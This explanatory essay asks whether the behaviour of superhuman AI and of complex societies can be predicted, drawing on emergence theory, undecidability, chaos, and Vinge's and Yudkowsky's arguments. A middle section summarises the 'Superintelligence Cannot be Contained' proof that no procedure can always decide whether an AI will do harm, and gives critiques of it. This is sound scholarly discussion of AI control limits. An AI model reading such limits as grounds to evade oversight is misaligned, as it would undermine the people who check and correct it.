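# Why the emergent properties of advanced AI and large societies are hard to know in advance

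## What the claim says and what counts as predicting

An emergent property is a property of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts and that none of them has alone. Examples are a person's opinions, which no single nerve cell holds, and a stock-market crash, which involves many traders. Philosophers have asked since the nineteenth century whether someone with full knowledge of the parts could work out such properties beforehand, and biologists, economists and computer scientists later took up the question. It now has practical importance for artificial intelligence (AI), because several companies are trying to build systems that outdo people at nearly every intellectual task and want to know how those systems will behave.

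According to one pessimistic view, nobody can fully understand a superhuman AI before anyone has built, run or observed it. On this view, such an AI resembles a brain or a financial market, whose behaviour also comes from the interaction of very many parts, and the unintended consequences of new technologies and institutions are also hard to foresee.

The part about side effects is much older than modern AI. In 1955 *Fortune* asked prominent Americans to imagine the country in 1980, and most of them, according to The Free Press, foresaw a fabulous future. The mathematician John von Neumann (1955), in *Can we survive technology?*, foresaw a crisis. He argued that faster machines had mostly enlarged the territory over which people operated, and that this expansion was now running into the finite size of the earth. He expected the crisis to grow well beyond all earlier patterns by 1980. He wrote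 that nobody could say when or how it would end, and he thought it presumptuous to answer firmly whether war would come. In an excerpt later reprinted by the Institute for Advanced Study, *Of Historical Note* (1955), he wrote that technological changes transform political and social relationships in ways that are "not a priori predictable", and that most "first guesses" about them turn out wrong. He offered this as a lesson of experience about society's response to technology. He was more confident about the technology itself, and forecast that nuclear reactors would become far more economical.

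Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has worked on quantum computing and neural networks, applies the argument to AI in a series of essays. To illustrate side effects, *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) cites asbestos, DDT, leaded petrol and the refrigerant gases called CFCs, all of which their inventors meant to be beneficial. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes von Neumann at length and defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that can rapidly learn to perform far better than an intelligent human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nielsen writes that people should "by definition" expect to fail to anticipate how such a system could act, because it will perceive possibilities that they do not. This argument relies heavily on the words "by definition". If a system sees options that people miss, some of its actions will surprise them, but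 it does not follow that they can foresee nothing about it. How much they can foresee depends on what kind of thing they are trying to derive and what they are deriving it from.

### Strong and weak emergence

In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill contrasted mechanical forces, whose joint effect is the sum of their separate effects, with chemical compounds, whose properties are not the sum of their ingredients' properties. In *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), C. D. Broad called a whole's behaviour emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from complete knowledge of the parts taken separately or in other combinations.

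Broad's idea is close to what philosophers now call strong emergence, a property that nobody could derive from the parts even in principle. In *Weak Emergence*, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997) examined a version in which the property of the whole also acts back on the parts, in a way that does not reduce to the parts' effects on one another. He granted that this was logically possible but found it "uncomfortably like magic". He also noticed that its recent defenders all cited the same few papers on embryonic cells and consciousness, most of them about twenty-five years old, which is a poor sign for a research programme. If brains or AI systems were strongly emergent, no study of their parts would ever be enough to predict them, but the pessimistic claim does not depend on strong emergence.

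Bedau defines his own notion, weak emergence, for a system *S* made of small parts, a rule *D* that governs how the states of the parts change from moment to moment, and a large-scale state *P* that consists wholly of states of the parts. *P* is weakly emergent if and only if one can derive it from *D* and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying *D* step by step and looking at the result. The external conditions are the starting state, whatever enters from outside and, where the rule involves chance, the outcome of each chance event. The work of simulating grows roughly in proportion to how far ahead one wants to see.

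Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. It runs on an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead and each with eight neighbours. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours were alive, and a live cell survives only if two or three were. Some patterns are easy to foresee. A five-cell shape called the glider returns to its original form every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. On an otherwise empty grid, anyone can therefore work out that it will be a million cells along the diagonal after four million steps, without simulating them.

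Another five-cell shape, the R-pentomino, is different. Its first step is simple enough to do by hand:

```
step 0      step 1
. # #       # # #
# # .       # . .
. # .       # # .
```

The cell in the centre has four live neighbours and dies. The other four live cells survive, and the two empty corners on the left, with three live neighbours each, come alive, which makes six. *The number of alive cells in Conway's Game of Life*, an entry in OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, continues the count with no evident order: 5, 6, 7, 9, 8, 9, 12, 11, 18, 11, and so on. According to LifeWiki's *R-pentomino*, every other connected shape of fewer than six cells settles down within ten steps, but the R-pentomino takes 1103. It leaves 25 small shapes with 116 live cells in total, according to LibreTexts' *Conway's conjecture*. Six are gliders that drift away forever, four flicker on the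 spot, and fifteen never change again, more than half of them two-by-two squares.

People found out whether the R-pentomino would grow for ever by running it, not by reasoning from the rule. Bedau writes that simulation is the only way "as far as anyone knows", and the only evidence that this pattern has no shortcut is that nobody has found one. He can make a firmer claim about Life as a whole, because Conway proved that its patterns can form a universal computer. The question whether an arbitrary pattern will ever settle is therefore undecidable, meaning that no single procedure gives the right answer in every case.

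A weakly emergent property can be predicted in principle. Bedau says that anyone given the rule and all the external conditions can simulate the system and know its future with certainty. In practice, a simulation works as a forecast only if it finishes before the system does, and only if somebody has the rule and the conditions to put into it.

### The other sense of "emergent", and how language models are made

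In machine learning, "emergence" has a second meaning. An emergent ability is a skill absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and researchers dispute how sudden these gains are. Nielsen (2023) says in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* that he uses the word in its original, philosophical sense. An ability might be emergent in that sense, as a property that no part of the model has alone, even if it appears smoothly and predictably as models grow.

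Most of the models in question are language models. A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the network stretches of text, and the network assigns probabilities to what comes next. The program then computes the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicted, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is further training of the resulting model on a smaller, specialised set of examples, such as helpful answers to questions. The developers choose the text, the size of the network and the training procedure, but they do not program the model's skills individually. They can read every weight, much as a player of Life can see every cell, but they learn what the model does mostly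 by running it.

### Five things one may try to predict

Calling a system "unpredictable" means little without saying what somebody tried to predict. A forecast may be a point prediction, which is about a single event, value or action. It may also be about a probability, a time of arrival, or a limit that the system will not cross. The economist Friedrich Hayek used the term "pattern prediction" for forecasting the general kind of order that will appear, without its details.

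Weather forecasting shows how much these tasks differ. Nobody can say whether rain will fall on a particular street at three in the afternoon five weeks from now. The laws governing air and water are well known, but small errors in measuring the present state of the atmosphere grow exponentially and soon make such a forecast unreliable. Yet past records give a reasonable estimate of the probability of rain on that date. Anyone can foresee the pattern of the seasons. Meteorologists know that the monsoon will reach Kerala, India, at the beginning of June, give or take a week or so, and they can rule out an afternoon at 100 °C. A forecaster who can't predict the single event can therefore do well at the other four tasks, with the same knowledge of the same system.

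Similarly, in Life one generally cannot tell whether a given random starting grid will soon produce a glider without running it. But Bedau points out that anyone who runs many random grids can measure how often gliders appear and state a law that a random grid quickly produces a glider with some probability *k*. He adds that most random grids do quickly produce one. The rule alone also shows that no disturbance can travel faster than one cell per step, because each cell responds only to its immediate neighbours. People learned when the R-pentomino settles only by running it, however, so a time of arrival is not always easier to predict than an event.

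In 1954 the United States exploded a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, on Bikini Atoll. As Nielsen recounts, its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had believed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium inside, would stay inert. In 1946 physicists had asked whether a thermonuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere and end almost all life on earth, and they correctly concluded that it would not. Within a decade, people in the same field were right about a limit on what such an explosion could do but wrong about the yield of a particular bomb by a factor of two and a half. A limit can be predicted without knowing the details if the reason for it holds whatever the details are.

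Nielsen applies this to superintelligence. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge had described "an opaque wall across the future", and Nielsen answers that the wall is not entirely opaque. A superintelligence will not prove that 2 + 2 = 5 or break the laws of physics. It probably will not find fast general methods for the hard search problems known as NP-complete either, though that rests on an unproved conjecture. These limits still leave room for a very wide range of conduct, good and bad.

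### Three obstacles

Forecasts of complex systems fail for reasons of three main kinds, and a given system may suffer from all of them.

The calculation may be too long to carry out. A computer runs the R-pentomino's 1103 steps in an instant, but water is harder. Physicists have studied it from first principles for some twenty years, and as far as Nielsen knew in 2023, they could not yet derive even the standard equations of fluid flow from the quantum equation that governs the molecules.

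The facts needed for a prediction may be missing. Nielsen imagines someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power who wants to practise medicine. This person might deduce that DNA is possible, but would have to observe human beings to learn that they contain it, because that depends on accidents of evolutionary history. Markets and AI systems also depend on facts that must be observed, such as what traders privately intend or what users will ask a model to do. How much one must observe is debatable. Nielsen once remarked that a superintelligence in 1800 could not have worked out nuclear weapons by thought alone. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that the sun was enough to raise the possibility of very large explosions, and that Newton had already puzzled over what powers it.

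Or the system may learn and react. People who hear a forecast may act on it and change the outcome it describes, which makes it a reflexive prediction. Nielsen imagines a truly convincing argument, published around 1940, that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire. Governments would have been much less likely to build the weapons, and the predicted disaster would not have come. A successful warning of this kind can therefore look false afterwards.

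Learning does not remove all regularity, however. Bedau describes a simulated world by Norman Packard in which agents search for food, reproduce and mutate, and their behaviour keeps changing what it takes to survive. Bedau and his colleagues expected natural selection to push the mutation rate towards a narrow band, roughly between one in a thousand and one in a hundred, where a population can both keep old strategies and try new ones. When they let the rate evolve, it fell into that band. They then scrambled the genes of every living agent at step 333,333, so that old strategies lost their value. The mutation rate rose sharply and later came back down, as their hypothesis implied. They could predict this pattern even in a population that kept adapting, although nobody could have foreseen the individual births and deaths. This was a favourable case for prediction, because the world was small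 and artificial and the experimenters had written its rules.

### Impossible for anyone, or not yet done by us

Each obstacle can be permanent or temporary, and arguments about AI often switch between the two senses. Bedau's definition uses the permanent sense. Even a "Laplacian supercalculator", an imaginary being with unlimited powers of calculation, would have to simulate Life, though she would do it far faster than people do. Missing facts can also limit every predictor, however capable. The forum essay *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* argues that even an ASI could not predict all the relevant consequences of its own actions, because its sensors would be noisy, its models of the world would be simplified, and its errors would grow as it acted on a larger scale. If so, the pessimistic claim applies to the ASI as well as to its makers.

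However, people often cannot predict something only because they have not worked it out yet. Around 2000, nobody knew whether the Game of Life contained patterns that repeat after exactly 19 or 41 steps. The rules had been public for decades and the question seemed hard, but people have since found both kinds of pattern with faster computers and better search methods. Nielsen warns that pessimists can show a kind of hubris when they go from "I don't know of a solution" to "there is no solution", and recalls the 1970s fears of unstoppable population growth.

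Climate science shows that an obstacle to prediction can be temporary. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, recalls that leading scientists in the early twentieth century, including Arrhenius and Ångström, disagreed about whether human emissions could warm the planet because they trusted different toy models. Satisfactory models began to appear in the 1950s and 1960s, and agreement followed in the 1980s and 1990s. He does not expect the study of ASI to follow the same course, because an ASI may act in some decisive way that people "intrinsically can't predict in advance". In that case the obstacle would be permanent, at least for human forecasters. But the argument concerns particular actions, and it leaves open whether people could forecast probabilities, patterns or limits for such a system, as they do for the climate without knowing the weather on a given day.

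Whether a test result counts as knowledge "before" the fact depends on what it is used to predict. A developer who runs a finished model in a closed laboratory has, in Bedau's terms, simulated it, so what she learns is no longer *ex ante* knowledge of the model. It may still be *ex ante* knowledge of what the model will do once millions of people use it, if the test included the conditions that matter. The developer has to guess at the external conditions, which include the users, their requests and the other machines the model will meet.

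## Proofs that some properties cannot be calculated from the parts

The fate of patterns in the Game of Life is undecidable because the patterns can form a computer, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can predict what every computer program will do. Most theorems about unpredictability in fully known systems rest on his result. To prove them, researchers show that a system, such as a grid of cells or a magnet, can carry out any computation. A method that could predict the system in every case could then also predict every program, which Turing proved impossible.

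### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. A program that counts to ten stops, while one that keeps adding 1 and stops only at a negative number never does. To solve the halting problem, someone would have to write a single program that reads the text of any program, together with an input for it, and always reports correctly whether that program will stop. Tachikawa (2022), in *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory*, gives a short proof that nobody can:

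1. Suppose that such a checker exists, and call it H.
2. Use H to write another program, D. It reads the text of any program P and uses H to find out whether P would stop if P received its own text as input. If H reports "yes", D enters an endless loop. If H reports "no", D stops.
3. Run D on its own text. If H reports that D will stop, D loops for ever. If H reports that D will never stop, D stops. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

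A faster or cleverer H would fail too. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that even a superintelligent machine would be a physical device, and that contemporary physics suggests no such device can compute what an ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory cannot. This limit on physical devices is a well-supported empirical claim rather than a theorem.

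The proof rules out a single method that works for every program, but many individual programs are still predictable, including the two counting programs above. The Collatz problem, for example, asks whether you always reach 1 if you keep halving a number when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Conway proved in 1972 that no single method settles every problem of this general type. *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) points out that the original problem may still have a provable answer.

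A few individual programs do behave in ways that cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. Tachikawa describes one that works through every possible proof from those axioms and stops if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms are consistent, the program runs for ever, but by a theorem of Kurt Gödel, nobody could then prove this from the axioms.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result about stopping to properties of the relation between a program's inputs and its outputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general method can determine which programs have it. For example, suppose there were a perfect test for whether a program doubles every number it receives. For any program T and input I, one could write a new program that runs T on I, discards the result, and then doubles whatever number the user supplied. The new program would double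 every number if T stops on I, and would never produce anything if T doesn't stop. The doubling test would therefore reveal whether T stops on I, which no test can do for every T and I. The same construction works for other properties of this kind.

### Checking an AI for harm

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. They assume harm can be defined precisely and ask whether a procedure could decide if any program R will harm people, given D, a description of the state of the world. They then imagine a program that runs any program T on any input I in isolation and does something harmful afterwards. This program harms people if and only if T halts on I, so a procedure that always predicted harm correctly would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

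Alfonseca and colleagues extend the theorem from arbitrary programs to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, on inputs as complex as the world. They conclude that nobody can compute a strategy that always stops the machine when it would do harm and otherwise lets it act.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge replied the following month with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the theorem but objects that engineers study particular programs, not arbitrary ones. Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, and researchers have proved that an operating system meets its specification. The reply also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary subroutines, since engineers could in principle build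 a very capable AI that does not. A person with pencil and paper can also follow any program, but few would call people unpredictable in principle for that reason.

This reply is right about the logic, and Fox's more formal study supports it. He found that Rice's theorem does not in general rule out deciding whether a machine has a trait such as being moral or contained. The theorem also applies only to checkers that always give a correct answer. A cautious inspector can avoid its limits by rejecting every program she cannot clear, though she will reject some harmless ones too.

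CSER's further claim, that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, is less convincing. Very small programs can be too hard to analyse for decades, even if nobody designed them to be. Alfonseca and colleagues cite the "busy beaver", the machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. When they wrote, mathematicians had identified it only for machines with fewer than five internal states. About 40 five-state machines seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved that they did. Mathematicians settled the five-state case in 2024, so that obstacle was temporary, but a modern AI system is far larger than a five-state machine.

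Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that proofs of safety will scale. Such proofs have worked for restricted programs with restricted inputs, such as train scheduling. But people want a superintelligence for problems like epidemics and poverty, where almost anything may be relevant. They also concede that people run billions of programs every day without a safety guarantee, and that approximate checks may have a very small error rate. Their theorem does not show whether anyone can build a powerful AI that is also easy to check, which is an engineering question.

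### From computers to magnets

In his 1972 essay "More Is Different", the physicist Philip Anderson opposed the view that once science has the fundamental laws, the rest is just detail. He argued that large systems can have properties that are difficult or impossible to deduce from their smallest parts, and that new principles apply in infinitely large ones. In *More Really is Different*, Gu, Weedbrook and colleagues (2008) found his examples largely speculative and set out to prove the claim for one model. Nielsen, one of the paper's four authors, later wrote the essays on superintelligence.

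Their model is the Ising lattice, which physicists first used for magnets and later for gases, protein folding and flocking. It is a grid of "spins", each in state 0 or 1, and each spin interacts only with its four neighbours. The energy of an arrangement is

E = Σ c<sub>xy</sub> s<sub>x</sub> s<sub>y</sub> + Σ M<sub>x</sub> s<sub>x</sub>

where s<sub>x</sub> is the state of spin x, c<sub>xy</sub> is the strength of the interaction between neighbours x and y, and M<sub>x</sub> is the strength of an outside magnetic field at x. The ground state is the arrangement with the least energy. In a periodic lattice the same block of interactions repeats over and over, so a short description contains all of its physics.

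With suitable values of c and M, spins can perform logical operations. If two neighbours, a and b, have the energy a + b − 2ab, the energy is 0 when they are equal and 1 when they differ, so in the ground state b is a copy of a. Slightly larger groups of spins can perform every other logical operation. Gu and colleagues combine such groups into blocks that apply the rule of a cellular automaton, a system of cells that change step by step, as those in Life do. For an automaton whose cells form a single line, successive layers of the lattice represent successive steps. A magnetic field along one edge fixes the starting state. The lattice has its least energy only if every block applies the rule correctly, so the ground state contains the automaton's entire history.

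Some automata can run any program. The ground state of a lattice that encodes one of them contains the program's result, and no general method can work it out. Gu and colleagues proved that averages over these lattices are no easier to predict than the details, unlike averages of the weather. They added "magnifier" blocks, large patches of spins that are all 1 or all 0 depending on whether a particular cell is alive. These patches make up most of the lattice, so its magnetisation, the share of spins in state 1, depends on the share of the automaton's cells that are alive over all time. That share depends on what the program does, so the magnetisation is undecidable. The number of ground states and the correlations between spins are also undecidable.

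So no single method can calculate the magnetisation of every such lattice from its interactions. Gu and colleagues add that for at least one specific lattice, nobody can prove the value of such a property. But they designed these lattices to perform computations, and they note that many periodic lattices have exact solutions.

Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015), in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap (short version)*, proved a similar theorem about quantum materials. The spectral gap is the energy needed to lift a material out of its lowest state, and a material is gapless if that energy shrinks to zero as the material grows without limit. Tachikawa explains that for any computer program, one can specify a grid of quantum particles whose lowest energy stays below −1/2 at every size if the program never stops, but is above +1/2 beyond a certain size if it does. Joining this grid to two well-understood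 materials, one with a gap and one without, makes the whole behave like one or the other depending on that energy. The size at which the behavior changes depends on how long the program runs, so testing larger and larger samples cannot rule out a change at a still larger size.

### Not knowing which variables will matter

A forecaster also has to know what to measure. The biologist Stuart Kauffman and his collaborators argue that evolution keeps producing new functions and niches, so nobody can list in advance the variables needed to describe future life. They call this unprestatability and distinguish it from ordinary unpredictability, in which we know the possible states but not which will occur.

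Palessandro (2026), in *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit*, shows that some properties of a system can be impossible to calculate even when the system is fully specified. His model has an infinite list of hidden switches, each set to 0 or 1, and a visible readout that may copy one of them at each step. In one version, the readout copies the switches in order, so every switch will eventually affect it. In another, the system runs every possible program, alternating between them one step at a time, and the readout copies switch *n* only when program *n* stops. Anyone can list the switches and compute the system's state at any given step, but no method can determine, for every switch, whether it will ever affect the readout.

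This obstacle disappears if the system is finite. A deterministic system with finitely many states must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat, so an observer with enough time could record all of its behavior. Gu and colleagues accept that most scientists regard finite systems as computable, but answer that physicists understand real materials through concepts, such as phase transitions, that strictly apply only to infinite systems. That is a good reason to study infinite lattices, but it does not make any actual magnet undecidable.

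However, the calculation may take too long to be practical. A system of just 300 on-off switches has about 10<sup>90</sup> possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Palessandro therefore accepts that describing a large finite system in advance may be impossible in practice. Tachikawa makes a similar point about quantum materials, for which the number of states grows exponentially with size.

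### Computational irreducibility

Even where a calculation must end, it may have no shortcut. Since the 1980s the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram has called such systems computationally irreducible, and Bedau's weak emergence relies on a similar idea. For a contrasting case, Pioneer Works' *Picture This* considers an idealised planet, for which a formula gives the outcome of a million orbits at once. Wolfram's favourite example of a system without such a formula is Rule 30, an automaton whose cells form a single line. To find a cell's next colour, look at its left neighbour, and then at the cell itself together with its right neighbour. The cell turns black if exactly one of these two places contains any black. From a single black cell the first rows are:

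```
step 0   . . . # . . .
step 1   . . # # # . .
step 2   . # # . . # .
step 3   # # . # # # #
```

The pattern soon looks random, but that doesn't prove there is no shortcut for calculating it. The literature often doesn't distinguish proofs from conjectures.

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, rigorously defined the idea. Roughly, a process is irreducible if every program that finds its *n*th state must compute close approximations of all the earlier states. They proved that nobody can compute the *n*th state of such a process faster than by simulating it. Showing that a particular system fits the definition requires a separate proof. Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, writes that there is still no such proof for Rule 110, another automaton of the same family, or for Langton's ant, a simulated insect that turns and repaints squares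 on a grid. People learned by watching the ant that it wanders for about 10,000 steps and then repeats a 104-step pattern that moves it away in a straight line.

Rule 110 is provably universal, which means it can run any program. According to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025), Matthew Cook showed that a simple scheme for rewriting strings of symbols can imitate any computer, and that Rule 110 can imitate the scheme. Some questions about Rule 110's behavior over unlimited time are therefore undecidable. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) goes further and concludes that finding the state of a cell requires simulating every step in sequence. Universality alone does not prove this, because an automaton may carry out a computation inefficiently, and another method may get the same result faster.

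Wolfram claims more broadly that most automata that look complex are irreducible, and that such systems are common in nature. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) note in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that this is a hypothesis based on numerical experiments. Irreducibility had not been proved even for Rule 30 when Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered money for an answer to whether finding the *n*th cell of its central column takes an effort at least proportional to *n*. He also reported that 500,025,038 of the first billion cells in that column are black, or nearly half, so a forecaster who cannot say what colour a distant cell will be can still make a good estimate of the probability that it is black.

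### Chaos

In a chaotic system the difficulty lies in measuring the starting point. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeat. Here are two runs that start one millionth apart:

| Step | Start at 0.300000 | Start at 0.300001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.08795 | 0.08793 |
| 10 | 0.04342 | 0.04297 |
| 15 | 0.17695 | 0.15051 |
| 20 | 0.94178 | 0.03313 |

The runs agree closely at step 10 but are unrelated by step 20. Trigonometry explains why. If the starting value is sin²θ, the next value is 4 sin²θ(1 − sin²θ) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ). Each step therefore doubles the angle, and after *n* steps the value is sin²(2<sup>n</sup>θ). Any error in the angle doubles as well. The error in *x* grows faster at some steps than at others, but on average it also doubles. Twenty doublings multiply it by 1,048,576, which is enough to spread an error of one in a million over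 the whole range from 0 to 1. Even a superhuman forecaster who measured the start a million times more precisely would gain only about twenty more steps.

The formula sin²(2<sup>n</sup>θ) is the kind of shortcut that an irreducible system lacks. Long-range forecasts of a chaotic system can therefore fail even when the system has a simple solution. Rule 30, by contrast, may have no shortcut even though its starting row can be known perfectly. The formula also gives reliable long-run odds. From almost any starting value, the number spends about a fifth of its time below 0.1 and another fifth above 0.9.

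*Prediction* (2010) estimates that an office contains about 10<sup>25</sup> air molecules, and that the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Physicists can still predict the pressure and temperature of the air without following any of the molecules.

### When a coarser description helps

Israeli and Goldenfeld asked how often systems that seem to have no shortcut can be coarse-grained, that is, described by fewer quantities. They took the 256 simplest automata, the family that includes Rules 30 and 110, grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single value, and looked for a new rule that would predict those values exactly.

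Rule 146, for instance, produces a seemingly random pattern. But if we group its cells in threes, count a group as black only when all three cells are black, and look at every third step, the groups follow Rule 128 exactly. Under Rule 128, a cell stays black only if both its neighbours are black too, so large black patches shrink from the edges at a steady rate. We can predict their decay without knowing what the individual cells will do.

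Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-grained description for 240 of the 256 automata. They found none for the other 16, including Rule 30, and could not tell whether they lacked computing power or there was some deeper reason. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, later used a faster search to find 56 further cases in which one of the 256 rules describes another at a coarser scale.

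Some of the 240 automata reduce only to others that are just as complicated, so the count is less encouraging than it sounds. Rule 110 reduces to a perfectly predictable rule, but the reduction is useless. It records only whether a block shows the sequence 01010, which can occur in the starting row but never afterwards, so the answer is "no" for every block after the starting row. *Prediction* cites the work as evidence that Rule 110 becomes relatively simple and predictable, but does not mention how little the description contains.

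Israeli and Goldenfeld argue in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that almost every automaton has some coarse description at large enough scales. But that description may not include the quantity a forecaster wants to predict. Magnetisation is also a coarse quantity, yet it is undecidable in the lattices of Gu and colleagues. Researchers have to find out separately for each system which averages are predictable.

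### One AI system, one society

A language model performs a fixed amount of arithmetic to produce each piece of text, so no halting problem arises for a single answer, and anyone with the weights can run the model to find out what it produces. Establishing that the model will behave well on every input is harder. If it can read 50,000 different word-pieces, there are about 10<sup>470</sup> possible inputs of just 100 pieces, far too many to test. The theorems do not rule out a single proof that covers every input, as the proof of Pythagoras' theorem covers every right-angled triangle, but they do not guarantee that such a proof exists for a given model or that people could find it.

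An AI agent that writes and runs its own programs comes closer to what Alfonseca and colleagues assumed, but its operators can make it finite by limiting its time and memory. They can also ask whether it will do harm within the next hour instead of whether it ever will. With a perfect simulation of the agent and its surroundings, they could answer that question by simulating the hour. Nobody can simulate the outside world that well, but the obstacle is a lack of facts and computing power, not the halting problem.

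The theorems apply even less directly to a society. All of them start from a complete set of rules, and nobody has one for an economy or a government. Because societies contain computers, some questions about their unlimited future are undecidable, such as whether any computer will ever find a contradiction in the axioms of mathematics. But the question of whether a bank will fail by next December has a deadline, and no theorem described here makes it undecidable. Chaos could still make the answer impossible to predict, but to establish that, an economist would need data showing that errors in measuring the economy grow fast enough to matter by then.

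## Whether people can predict an agent more capable than themselves

Undecidability and chaos limit every forecaster, however clever. A separate argument applies only to forecasters less capable than the agent they want to predict, and it began with a problem in writing fiction. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, once submitted a story about amplified human intelligence. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI, quotes his account of the editor's rejection letter, which began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

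### Vinge's wall

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and that it would create still greater intelligence at a quickening pace. He called this event the Singularity and thought people could not predict what would follow it. Science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel its effect, as an "opaque wall" across the future. They had once set their most fantastic stories millions of years ahead, but now their careful extrapolations soon reached a point beyond which they could not know what would happen.

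Vinge thought a superhuman mind might differ from ours as profoundly as ours differs from a dog's, and that this difference would be a greater obstacle to prediction than speed. He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. He admitted that he had only analogies to offer about what would follow the creation of a superhuman mind. The dog analogy is weak in one respect, because people, unlike dogs, can reason in general terms about minds different from their own.

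The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already found a problem with defining the Singularity as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. In a 1997 mailing-list message, *Re: Black Goo*, he pointed out that such a point depends on who is predicting and when, and would not exist for someone who found a way to make a meaningful prediction. The following year the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did, as he records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

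In a comment quoted in Yampolskiy's *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He added that if several independent agents competed, people could use economic theory to predict some of their behaviour. He also argued that people could influence the first superintelligence's values because they would build it. Someone who knew which values its builders were likely to hold could then list a fairly small number of states towards which the world might move.

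Bostrom's predictions are conditional forecasts of patterns and outcomes. The first assumes that a superintelligence would have a use for more space and matter, and the last that its builders would succeed in giving it the values they intended. Vinge's own position was by then more modest. In *Singularity: Vinge responds* (1998), he claimed that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past, which is compatible with all of Bostrom's predictions.

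### Unknown moves, known result

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI safety, turned Vinge's remark about fiction into an argument about agents in general. His main example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves yourself. Programmers who build a program that plays better than they do therefore cannot predict all its moves. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean unpredictability. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* adds the conditions that the game must be too complicated for perfect play and that the forecaster must work without a machine's help.

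The same programmers can be confident about who will win. Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, which they calculate from the results of past games. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>)

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a lead of 800 points, the power of ten is 10<sup>−2</sup>, or 0.01, and the expected score is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

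| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

Suppose a spectator has a 50% chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves, which would be impressive. The chance of guessing all forty moves in a game is one in 2<sup>40</sup>, or about one in a trillion. So the spectator will almost certainly get some moves wrong, even though they can be nearly certain who will win.

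A small rating lead gives much less confidence. Deep Blue won its 1997 match by only 3.5 to 2.5, according to *Chess and Informatics*. The rating formula gives that score for a lead of about 60 points, so nobody could have been sure who would win any single game. The forecast also depends on games already played. A new program has no rating, and its designers may know that it will search for winning moves without knowing how good it is at finding them.

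Arbital uses an imaginary program called RandomBlue to show that confidence about who will win does not come from guesses about individual moves. In each position, you write down how likely you think Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue then picks a move at random with those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you conclude that it has found something you missed and that you are more likely to lose, whereas you conclude that the same move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

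### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presents a more general version of the chess argument as a proof. He defines unpredictability as our inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which specific actions an intelligent system will take, even if we know its final goals. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
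2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The supposition in step 1 is about the superintelligence's decisions in general, so the proof shows only that no one can predict all of them. For example, a beginner can predict Deep Blue's next move with certainty when it has only one legal move, without having a grandmaster's skill.

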